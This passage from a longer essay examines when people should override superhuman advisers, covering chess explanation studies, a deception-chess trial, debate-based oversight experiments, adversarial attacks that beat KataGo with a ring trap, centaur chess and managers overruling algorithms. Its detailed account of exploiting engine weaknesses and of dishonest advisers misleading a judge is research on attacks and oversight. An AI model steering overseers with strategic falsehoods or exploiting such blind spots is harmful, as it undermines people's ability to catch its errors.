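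Schut and colleagues fairly call this a proof of concept. The result makes it plausible that the best players can pick up unfamiliar ideas from only four examples of each, without verbal explanation. It doesn't show that the players retained the ideas or won more games with them.

### Teaching people who are not grandmasters

*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that few researchers have tried to use the knowledge of game engines to teach people. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), a study outside board games, included the comparison group that the experiment with grandmasters lacked. It arranged participants in generations. Each participant watched a replay of a demonstrator's solution to a small network puzzle, repeated it and then tried the puzzle alone. Some lineages of learners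 began with an AI that used a counterintuitive strategy, while others contained only humans.

Participants also described their strategies in writing, so the researchers could check whether people in the AI trees had recognised the counterintuitive strategy or only copied it. They found that the machine's strategy could spread and survive from one generation to the next. But a network puzzle with one learnable trick is far simpler than Go, where a player must also know when an idea applies.

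The evidence on ordinary chess players comes from records rather than a controlled experiment. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examined 3,000 players on Lichess, a free chess server, who had played at least one game against a program. Players who used AI to analyse their losses to programs later played more accurately against humans, but the total number of games they analysed had no clear effect. The estimated benefit of analysing one loss was as large as that of raising a player's rating by a standard deviation, which seems far too much to learn from one game. Players who go back over their defeats are probably also more determined to improve in other ways, and the records don't show how much of the benefit came from that determination rather than from the analysis.

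### Putting an engine's reasons into words

Grandmasters can learn from examples alone because they already know so much about chess. A weaker player would probably need an explanation, which chess engines don't supply. In an interview quoted in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand said that humans can still disagree with engines but can no longer explain why.

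One obstacle may be that human concepts fit the machine's calculations poorly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The network may still use these concepts in the deeper layers in a form that is harder to detect, so the drop doesn't prove that it plays using ideas humans lack.

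Cui and colleagues tried to describe an engine's plan in words a player could follow. For each of 100 chess puzzles, they collected the engine's best moves against up to three likely replies at each turn. A language model turned this tree of moves into a written description. The researchers then tested whether each description helped someone play the puzzle, including against replies the player handled badly. This is a stricter test than asking whether the text sounds sensible, because a sensible-sounding description of one expected line becomes useless as soon as the opponent leaves it.

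The descriptions helped, though usually less than the tree itself, so they lost some of its information. Naming the relevant ideas, such as a fork (one piece attacking two others), made little difference. A player who knows that a position contains a fork still has to find it. Most of the test players were language models, and Cui and colleagues warn against relying on them in place of humans. Even when a description helps a person, they may only be deferring to its instructions. They would have to solve new puzzles to show that they had learned.

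*AI Finds A Way* (2026) is more optimistic, claiming that people can learn from superhuman models more easily than ever because the models can now explain their moves in English. But Press and Golubev (2026) found in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that fluent English is not enough. They asked eight language models why the chess engine Stockfish preferred one move to another. The models had to state each reason as a rule that a computer could check, such as "Black has a pawn on d6".

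A good rule should be true in positions that follow the better move and false in those that follow the worse one. Press and Golubev added a harder third group of positions, in which play began with the better move but a later mistake lost the advantage. A rule that only describes where some pieces stand remains true after the mistake and fails this test. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, measured on positions the model had not seen.

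When asked directly, the models averaged between 3% and 17%. One explanation from Claude Fable 5 required only that the white queen stand on d1 and the black queen on a5. It fitted the examples but had nothing to do with why the move was good. The scores rose to between 17% and 30% when each model first built a collection of rules that separated 100,000 winning positions from 100,000 losing ones, then chose its explanations from it.

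These scores are not the share of moves that a model explained correctly, since a rule that is right about two groups and always wrong about the third scores zero, although it carries some information. With eight positions in each group, guessing by coin toss would average about 35%, because it would get about half of each group right. Even so, the best models often gave reasons that no longer held after a small change in the position, and a player who learned chess from such reasons would learn many false rules.

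### A weak player with three advisers

In 2023 a chess player who writes on the forum LessWrong as Zane began to test how well someone could judge advice from stronger players. A weak player faced an opponent who should usually beat him. Three advisers, each stronger than the opponent, could suggest moves and argue for them. One wanted the weak player to win, and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. The set-up is harsher than consulting a Go engine, because two of the advisers are trying to mislead the player, but it also requires him to choose between arguments he may be unable to check.

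*Deception Chess*, Zane's report on the first trial, describes a game that lasted about two and a half hours. The weak player, Alex, had an estimated rating of 800 to 900, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. He played against a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Alex won, which suggests that the advice helped. But if the estimated ratings were right, he was about 400 points weaker than the program, which on the usual rating scale would have given him up to about a 9% chance of winning without advice. The program also made several poor moves.

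Zane was the honest adviser. At move 17 Adam, one of the two dishonest advisers, suggested a bad pawn move and met little resistance because Zane overlooked the best reply. At move 21 Zane recommended a queen move. The other dishonest adviser, who writes as Aphyer, privately agreed with Zane but warned that Black might trap the queen and that Zane was probably plotting. Alex believed him and played a more cautious move. Later engine analysis showed that the danger Aphyer had invented was real and that the cautious move was best, so Aphyer had accidentally steered Alex away from bad advice.

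Alex finished the game 70% confident that Aphyer was the honest adviser. He had judged the advisers badly but still won, because he concentrated on the moves. He asked whether each suggestion left him better off than the alternatives, played safe when he couldn't tell, and trusted a move more when all three advisers supported it. That last rule makes sense when one adviser is known to be honest, since unanimous support must include that adviser, but it fails if the honest adviser is mistaken.

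Caution also carried a risk. At move 30 Zane proposed a pawn advance that he thought would win simply, but it appeared to give something away, and the others were suspicious. Alex chose another move and was far enough ahead to win anyway, but in a closer game the refusal could have lost him the game.

Alex found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of them himself. This was partly because the dishonest advisers recommended good moves for much of the game, hoping to betray him later. Aphyer said the program collapsed before he had a real chance to do so. With more capable liars or a larger gap in skill, Alex might not have been able to tell which suggested move was better.

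Zane organised only one more game, which is too few to measure anything. In a useful version, each weak player would play several dozen games alone, several dozen with one honest adviser and several dozen with the mixed group. Players would also need to play some games following a randomly chosen adviser at each move. If they did no better when they chose which adviser to follow, any benefit over playing alone would have come from the quality of the suggestions rather than from the players' judgement.

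A judge who relies on past results can also reward the wrong adviser. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, studied two advisers competing for the same person's attention. They show that an adviser whom the person is ignoring can gain influence by giving false information. Agreeing with the favoured adviser gives the person no reason to switch, but if the ignored adviser contradicts a favourite who is right 70% of the time, he will look better in the other 30%. In their experiments, such a strategic adviser won more influence than an honest one, over individuals and over groups that could discuss the decision.

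Although two copies of a Go engine don't compete for attention in this way, the result is a warning for anyone who consults several human experts about an engine's advice. The expert who disagrees most boldly may have the most to gain from doing so.

### One adviser or two opposed ones

Larger experiments have tested the debate scheme proposed by Irving and colleagues. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two language models a story and a question with two possible answers. Each model argued for one answer, and a judge who had not read the story picked a winner. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

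The researchers tested judges with two debating opponents and with a single adviser, whom they assigned to argue for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others. Judges did worse with the single adviser. An adviser arguing for a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, but in a debate the opponent can quote that passage.

These judges didn't have the text, but they had the skill to understand the decisive sentence once a debater quoted it. A Go player watching an engine has the opposite problem, because he can see the whole board but can't judge how good the position is.

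Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closer to his situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, as well as on texts that only the debaters could see. Debate again beat a single adviser assigned at random to argue for a right or wrong answer. Compared with judges answering alone, debate helped on the hidden texts but gave mixed results on the other tasks. The earlier success therefore depended at least partly on giving judges information they lacked. The judges were also models, and human experts may fail in different ways.

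Even an accurate judge can do worse than someone who always defers, if the adviser is good enough. Suppose an adviser is wrong five times in 100, and a human who hears both sides rejects 88% of its wrong recommendations and 12% of its right ones, in line with the accuracy in the story experiment. Following all the advice gives 95 right choices. Judging each recommendation avoids 4.4 errors but loses 11.4 good choices. By the override condition, the debates would help only if the average loss from an error were more than about 2.6 times the average gain from a good recommendation. In the experiments, the single advisers were wrong about half the time, so catching errors helped far more than it would with a superhuman engine.

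### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

An adviser's explanation can make people better at telling good advice from bad, or just more willing to accept all of it. To find out which, an experiment must include bad advice and count how often people accept it.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested AI advice with and without explanations. People working with the AI outperformed people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't increase that benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The AI was only about as accurate as its users, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a superhuman adviser. If anything, a user who can't solve the problem should find it harder to spot a bad explanation.

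Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught online workers two basic chess tactics with up to ten practice puzzles, followed by five test puzzles. After a mistake in practice, everyone saw the recommended move. Some received no reason for it, others an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous"), and others a useful one that named the tactic and the pieces involved. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied, whatever its quality, and recommend judging explanations by whether people can act on them rather than by satisfaction. All the recommended moves were correct, so the study doesn't show whether useful reasons would have helped anyone reject a bad move.

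The participants were also poor judges of their own ability. Their ratings of themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts had no detectable relation to how well they did. How expert they felt would therefore have been a poor guide to when to override an adviser.

Stronger players are not much better at recognising a sound explanation, according to the human study by Press and Golubev. Fifteen titled chess players gave 232 verdicts on pairs of explanations for why one position was better than another. They preferred the explanation with the higher test score 61% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 72%. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On pairs where all the judges agreed, the preference for the higher score rose to 78%, but with only 71 verdicts the interval ran from 53% to 95%. Although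 these players had both positions in front of them and knew far more chess than most people who consult an engine, they could not reliably tell better reasons from worse ones.

Greater compliance can still be an advantage. Take the judge in the earlier example, who rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 30% of right ones from an adviser that is wrong five times in 100. Suppose explanations make him more trusting, so that he rejects only 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Over 100 recommendations, he accepts one more wrong one and 19 more right ones. He gains unless the extra error does more than 19 times as much harm as an average right recommendation does good. With an adviser that is wrong half the time, he would accept ten more of each, so he would lose if errors did more harm than right recommendations did good.

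A judge can catch errors more easily when an explanation includes something he can test. For example, he can check whether a pawn really forks the king and rook, or play out the reply that an opposing adviser proposes. A confident summary of the adviser's view, on its own, gives him little more evidence than the recommendation did.

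## Stress tests: errors of superhuman Go programs that people can see

People in the chess experiments often couldn't tell good advice from bad, even when they had an explanation to check. KataGo makes one kind of error that is much easier to judge. It sometimes lets an opponent capture a huge group of stones that a beginner could have saved. This weakness almost never appears in ordinary games. Researchers found it by training a second program to beat KataGo.

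### A poor player that beats KataGo

KataGo learned from games against itself, so its opponents shared its judgement. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's weights. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

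The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It led KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the protected version, and it found a weakness that has been much harder to remove.

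This second attacker is a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Yet it beat KataGo, even without the passing trick:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

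A visit is roughly one simulation in the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each and could be off by ten points or more. Even so, more search clearly helps but doesn't solve the problem. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

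KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no single scale of strength can predict all these results. An engine's rating reflects its average strength over the positions that come up in ordinary games, which may rarely include the positions it handles worst. An engine can therefore be far stronger than every human on average and still lose from positions that a novice would win.

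### How the trap works

To set the trap, the attacker first places a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones join up into a closed ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo could usually prevent this by capturing the stones inside the ring, where the attacker has little room to defend them.

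In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10 because the attacker had opened so badly. The attacker began to build the inner camp at move 20 and to surround the ring at move 74. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and would then have won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. The team's Go expert thought even someone with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

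David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same empty points repeatedly as information travels round the ring, making the ring seem to have far more room than it has. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but left the safety of the groups and the best next moves unchanged. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This shows that the closed shape matters, though it doesn't prove that repeated counting is the reason.

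KataGo's displayed win rate gives almost no warning of this error. It typically stays above 99% for most of a game that KataGo goes on to lose, and often falls only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate was also slow to fall in game 4 against Lee Sedol, but with this error the delay happens regularly. A player who overrides the engine only when its win rate drops would step in too late.

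### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. Without a computer's help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on KGS. JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, though Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls it simply KataGo.

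Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. The wins are therefore very weak evidence of Pelrine's general strength compared with the program's, because he had found a method against which the program's strength did not help.

He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 visits per move. At 4,096 visits, he won only six of nine games against Leela Zero, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, SAI and FineArt, a Chinese engine. Pelrine said learning the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", Mezha.Media reports.

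Once someone had pointed out the weakness, a strong amateur could exploit it by himself. But a program discovered it, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. KataGo had been available since 2019, and professionals and amateurs had studied with it for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw.

### Three attempts at repair

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, only 0.08% of its self-play games started from these positions, to preserve its strength in normal play. The original attacker won none of 400 games against a May 2023 network that searched ahead. But after further training against repaired networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

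Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether longer or different training would make KataGo better at resisting attacks. They attacked two later KataGo networks that had trained on more ring positions. They also put a copy of the original network through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this process to the arms race in cybersecurity.

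Their third repair replaced the type of network. KataGo's networks at the time built up their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which Wu thought might explain the trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals. They then trained a new attacker against each network:

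| Repaired network | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | not reported | 78% |

The two KataGo networks faced different attackers, so the table doesn't show that the later one was more fragile. All four networks lost to rings again. Some rings were larger and others enclosed a smaller camp, but a person who could defend against one version could almost certainly defend against the rest. The networks had learned to handle the training examples without learning the general idea.

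Another attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network, at 512 visits, with a trick that needed no ring. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo could not recapture, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. Losing the two stones brought a dead group of the attacker's stones back to life. The trick worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

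The nine rounds of defence also left KataGo weaker than the original version, which won 66% of its games against the repaired copy at equal search. A user who never meets a hostile opponent might therefore prefer the original. The repaired copy still has a serious weakness that a hostile opponent can exploit.

Other AI models show the same pattern. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of AI models, most defences answer particular attacks, and an attacker needs only one route that those defences leave open. Finding attacks to train on also takes a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used about 18 times as much on the attackers as on the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to find situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. If this method worked well on Go engines, developers could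 train on many more failures, but attackers could also find failures with less computing power.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well today's KataGo would resist such attacks. KataGo's switch to transformers in August 2026 doesn't guarantee a fix, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested had the same weakness. But that network was small and had received less than 2% as much training as KataGo's May 2024 network, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would solve the problem.

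KataGo's release notes, the latest of which is *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), also describe an experimental feature from October 2025 that makes it easier for a user to correct the engine during analysis. If the user plays out a line of moves and the engine finds a good move there that it had missed, the engine is far more likely to take that move into account when the user returns to the earlier position. The feature is off by default, and it helps only if someone suspects a problem and explores the right line.

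### Whether a player would have objected

Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can find the right defence to these attacks virtually 100% of the time. But their test for this kind of reliability involves a hypothetical all-knowing observer who chooses when the human takes over. A player using an engine has no such observer, so he has to notice for himself that one recommendation among a hundred is wrong while the display shows a 99% chance of winning.

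The games on KGS offer some evidence that people avoid the trap without help. Amateurs choosing their own moves beat the attacker often enough to keep its rank at 17 kyu. However, the attacker planned its moves as if it were facing KataGo, so its traps didn't suit human opponents. The amateurs also had no superhuman adviser telling them that their stones were safe. With such an adviser, a player who had learned to distrust his own doubts about engine moves might well have let the ring be captured.

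A player who reads the position should be able to notice the danger. In a sample of lost games where KataGo searched relatively little, its last chance to save the ring came about six moves before the capture. In games at 10 million visits, it came about eight moves before. A decent player can often read a forced sequence of that length and point to the exact stones he is about to lose. His objection would then rest on something he could check, unlike the objections to Move 37, which rested on a general rule.

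He might also reject many sound moves. Strong engines often leave a group that looks threatened alone because it is safe or because a move elsewhere is worth more. A player who defended every such group would avoid the ring trap but waste moves in most other games. An early KataGo network behaved somewhat like this. Wang and colleagues found that it escaped some of the attacker's traps because it made many defensive moves when far ahead, apparently without detecting the danger. They compare it to human beginners, who defend at random because they can't tell when they need to.

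Nobody has measured how many sound moves people would reject to catch these errors. An experiment could show players an engine's recommendations in a mix of positions, some with a doomed ring and others with a surrounded but safe group, without telling them which was which. Wu's training examples would be a good starting point because they include versions of the same ring with different amounts of room. How often players rejected the recommendations in each kind of position would give the catch rate and false-alarm rate needed for the override condition.

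Until then, invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a player follows an engine through 100 ordinary games, or about 10,000 recommendations, and a single ring error turns one certain win into a certain loss. Catching it gains him 100 percentage points of winning chance. If he also rejects 1% of the sound moves, and each rejection lowers his winning chance by 2 points, he loses 200 points and would have done better to defer throughout. If he overrides the engine only when he can read out the capture of a ring, he might reject five sound moves by mistake and lose 10 points, which would leave him 90 points better off than if he had always deferred.

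### When an opponent chooses the positions

If the same player's opponent knows about the ring, he can set the trap in all 100 games. A player who catches only half the errors then saves 5,000 points, so even the careless habit that lost him 200 points before is well worth having. The engine and the player are the same, but the error rate has changed because the opponent decides which positions arise.

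A long record of success in ordinary games is therefore good evidence of how often a program errs by chance, but poor evidence of how it will perform against someone looking for its weaknesses. War is more like the second case, because an enemy gains by steering an adviser into situations it misjudges. Bad weather or faulty equipment may also expose a weakness, but an enemy who finds one can deliberately recreate the situation that exposed it.

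Keeping an engine private gives only partial protection. Pelrine beat JBXKata005 after studying attacks on a different version of KataGo. The attacking program, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An opponent can therefore practise on a public engine and try the method on a private one. Changing the engine may force the opponent to redo some of that work. After further training against the repaired networks, the attacking program won only 56% of its games against the original KataGo, down from 97%.

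Consulting a second engine may not help much either. Players have beaten KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo with rings, and self-play probably contributes to this shared weakness. A human judge is much weaker than any of these engines but makes different kinds of errors, so he can usefully check whether a large group is about to die, even if he should defer to the engine on almost everything else.

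## Field studies: what happens when people override better advice

Since the late 1990s, some chess events have let players consult engines during play, and in some of these events engines have also competed alone. Outside board games, researchers have studied managers, judges and child-welfare staff who can overrule an algorithm.

### When humans still made chess engines stronger

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a chess program. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any kind of help, including several engines at once and human teammates. Players call a human working with an engine a "centaur".

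Two American amateurs with three computers won a freestyle chess tournament in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In an essay quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. Their better way of working outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. On this account, they won more by choosing what the engines examined than by overruling them.

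A tournament winner alone doesn't show how much the humans added. In the next tournament of this kind, a team using the powerful Hydra computer came first. Vasik Rajlich came second with the help of Rybka, an engine he wrote and must have known as well as anyone. Rybka playing without human help came third, only one place below him, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

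A larger comparison gave mixed results. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to judge play from 2005 to 2008. It compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by engines alone, so each group should have about half of the top 100 places if neither were better. The teams took 85 of those places when performances were ranked by how often moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly less than half when they were ranked by average error size. The teams may have found the best move more often but lost more when they missed it. Alternatively, the engines may have benefited from more time, since the engine matches with the smallest errors allowed longer thinking than most freestyle games.

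By 2014 the human contribution was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports on a tournament he directed, in which 30 players could choose before each round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines alone:

| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
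| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The centaurs played White more often, which is an advantage in chess because White moves first. If they had played each colour equally often, these results would give them about 54% of the points. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so luck could explain the whole lead. One privately developed engine, which ran on unusually powerful computers, scored 50% in its 30 games against centaurs.

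Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, thought that humans helped by choosing promising openings, deciding how long to spend on each position and comparing engines that disagreed. They could also choose between moves that an engine rated as equal. But they took longer to move, made operating mistakes and sometimes interrupted an analysis that would have found the best move. Juan Molina, who played in the tournament, complained in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* that other reports had overlooked how much blunders and missed games affected the results.

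In one game Erdogan Günes chose between a rook move, which led to an equal endgame, and a queen check. Several engines rated both as roughly drawn, and he played the rook move. The check would have won, but only through a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears about ten moves later. In tests afterwards, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to show even a minimal advantage for the check, while Stockfish found the win in three minutes. Günes's opponent had noticed the check during the game because a third engine, Komodo, was analysing it. Nickel thought Günes had trusted the engines' evaluations too much. Günes didn't need to calculate better than the engines to find the win, because he could have used their disagreement to decide which move to analyse longer.

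At a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first, and the best centaur (a human playing with an engine's help) came third. In the forum discussion *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Molina (posting as Ozymandias) gave interim results that separate each player's centaur games from the games that player left to an engine. Of the seven players with at least five games of each kind, four had a higher performance rating when they left the engine alone, and three when they took part. Together the seven scored 51.5% in 65 engine games and 50% in 74 centaur games. These results show no sign that the humans added anything, but they are rough evidence because nearly all the games were draws, players chose when to take part, and Molina corrected some results by hand.

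### Correspondence chess today

Centaurs in freestyle events were often short of time. Correspondence players can spend days or weeks on a move, and their international federation allows engines, so correspondence chess gives a human the best chance to contribute. Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd world correspondence championship, which ended in 2022. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* he denied that the best computers had simply won, writing that the new opening moves and long manoeuvres in his recent games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed".

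Edwards gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a paper he wrote after winning the title. In one position, engines recommended that White castle because this led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that this endgame was a draw because Black could block White on the dark squares. He moved a rook instead and won the resulting endgame. The engines of the time would have had to search much further ahead to distinguish the two endgames. In a 2017 game, he played a bishop move that seems at first to lose a piece. He had found it before the game and confirmed it with a computer.

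Edwards could check his reasons for both decisions by analysis, as a Go player can read out a ladder that an engine has misjudged. He believes such chances have become rare since engines began to use neural networks. In his world championship game against Sergey Osipov, he tried to force a pawn forward in a locked position by moving his pieces back and forth. One step of the plan took 37 moves. He thought the next step was possible but would need more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, enough for his opponent to claim a draw. The game was drawn.

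Recent championships have produced almost no ordinary wins:

| World championship final | Games counted | Ordinary wins |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 120 | 1 |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 126 | 0 |
| 34th, from December 2024 | about 57 | 0 |

The figures for the 32nd final, from The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), exclude a clerical blunder and a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards's two wins came from that blunder and a game against that player. In the 33rd final, the only ten wins came after a competitor died suddenly, and ten players shared the title (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2025). Tani notes with regret in the 2026 report of the same name that 54% of the games in the 34th final had ended by 23 August 2026, all in draws.

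The draws don't prove that the humans contribute nothing. Every competitor has engines, so these events never compare a centaur with an engine alone. A player could also improve slightly on his engine and still draw every game, because a small advantage in chess is usually not enough to win. Organisers could test this by entering engines without human help, giving them the same hardware and time, and starting the games from unbalanced positions so that fewer end in draws.

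A contributor to the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, who says he was once a highly ranked player, argues that humans still help by reading opening books, looking for an error and steering an opponent towards it. This is plausible, but it means choosing where the engine will be most useful rather than overruling it. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reports the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because the human would soon be only a liability. The clerical blunder in the 32nd final shows how a human can be a liability even when his engine plays well.

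### When a combination beats its stronger member

Experiments on other tasks show a pattern similar to the one in games, although one reply to Gwern's prediction was that nobody can generalise from games with complete information to everything people do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

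On average, a person and an AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them was better alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average effect as a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this is a modest loss that puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the stronger member's results. The site also describes combinations as worse than either member alone, but the figure doesn't show that, because a person with AI help can do better than he would by himself and still do worse than the AI.

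Combinations of people and AI tended to beat either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, MIT Sloan reports. When the AI was better, giving people the final decision made the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) cites a task in which an AI system identified fake reviews with 73% accuracy and people were less accurate.

The override condition explains why it is hard for the weaker member to help. A review is either fake or genuine, so every rejected verdict either corrects an error or introduces one. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the rejections correct an error. With 27 wrong verdicts and 73 right ones in 100, a person must reject wrong verdicts at more than 2.7 times the rate of right ones. Someone who rejects 30% of the wrong verdicts and 15% of the right ones corrects about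 eight errors and introduces about eleven.

Combinations did better at creating something, such as a text, than at making decisions. This is probably because a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and change the rest, while someone making a decision often has to accept or reject the advice as a whole.

The average of −0.23 is not a forecast for people who work with today's systems, because all these experiments are at least three years old and the AI systems in them were mostly not superhuman. With a much stronger adviser, each override is more likely to be a mistake. But people may also learn to override it less often, and someone who almost always follows its advice loses very little.

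### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Workplace algorithms are also rarely superhuman, even where they are better than people on average, and the people who can overrule them often have information that the algorithm lacks. A manager who interviews an applicant, for example, learns something that a test score leaves out. A Go player has no such advantage, because the engine also has the full board position. If people's overrides often fail even with extra information, a Go player's overrides of an engine should do no better, unless the player can read out a specific error.

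Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could hire whomever they liked. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, according to an early version of the paper, so the economists could compare locations that had the test with those that did not have it yet. With the test, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

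The economists then compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. The more often a manager overruled the test, the sooner that manager's hires left, on average. If managers had overruled it because they noticed something valuable in interviews, those who did so more often should have made better hires, or at least no worse ones. In the news report *Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers* (2015), Hoffman said that people are usually overconfident about what they can learn about an applicant.

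The study compared managers rather than individual decisions, so it doesn't show what share of overrides turned out well. Managers who often overrule the test may also be worse at keeping their staff for other reasons. Length of employment is only one measure of a good hire, since a quick worker who leaves after a year may be worth more than a slow one who stays for three. Hoffman and colleagues cautiously conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and "not only because they have superior private information".

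Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, note that most firms let managers overrule a data-driven tool because the managers might have information that the tool lacks. They studied a chain that sells car parts. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Zalando, a European online retailer, where algorithms set the prices of most products but managers monitor those prices and can change them.

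A firm can test whether its managers' knowledge improves profits by asking them to submit every change they want to make to the algorithm's decisions, carrying out a random half and comparing the profits on the two halves. Because the changes are chosen at random, better managers or easier products can't explain a difference. The firm would also learn which products the changes help, for instance new ones with too little sales history for the algorithm to use. Hospitals and courts could not easily do this, since few people would accept a random choice between a professional's judgement and a program's when someone's health or freedom is at stake.

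### Judges who departed from a risk score

In the United States, judges often decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Many courts give them a score that estimates the defendant's risk of misconduct, such as failing to appear in court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined such decisions in one American city, beginning in October 2016.

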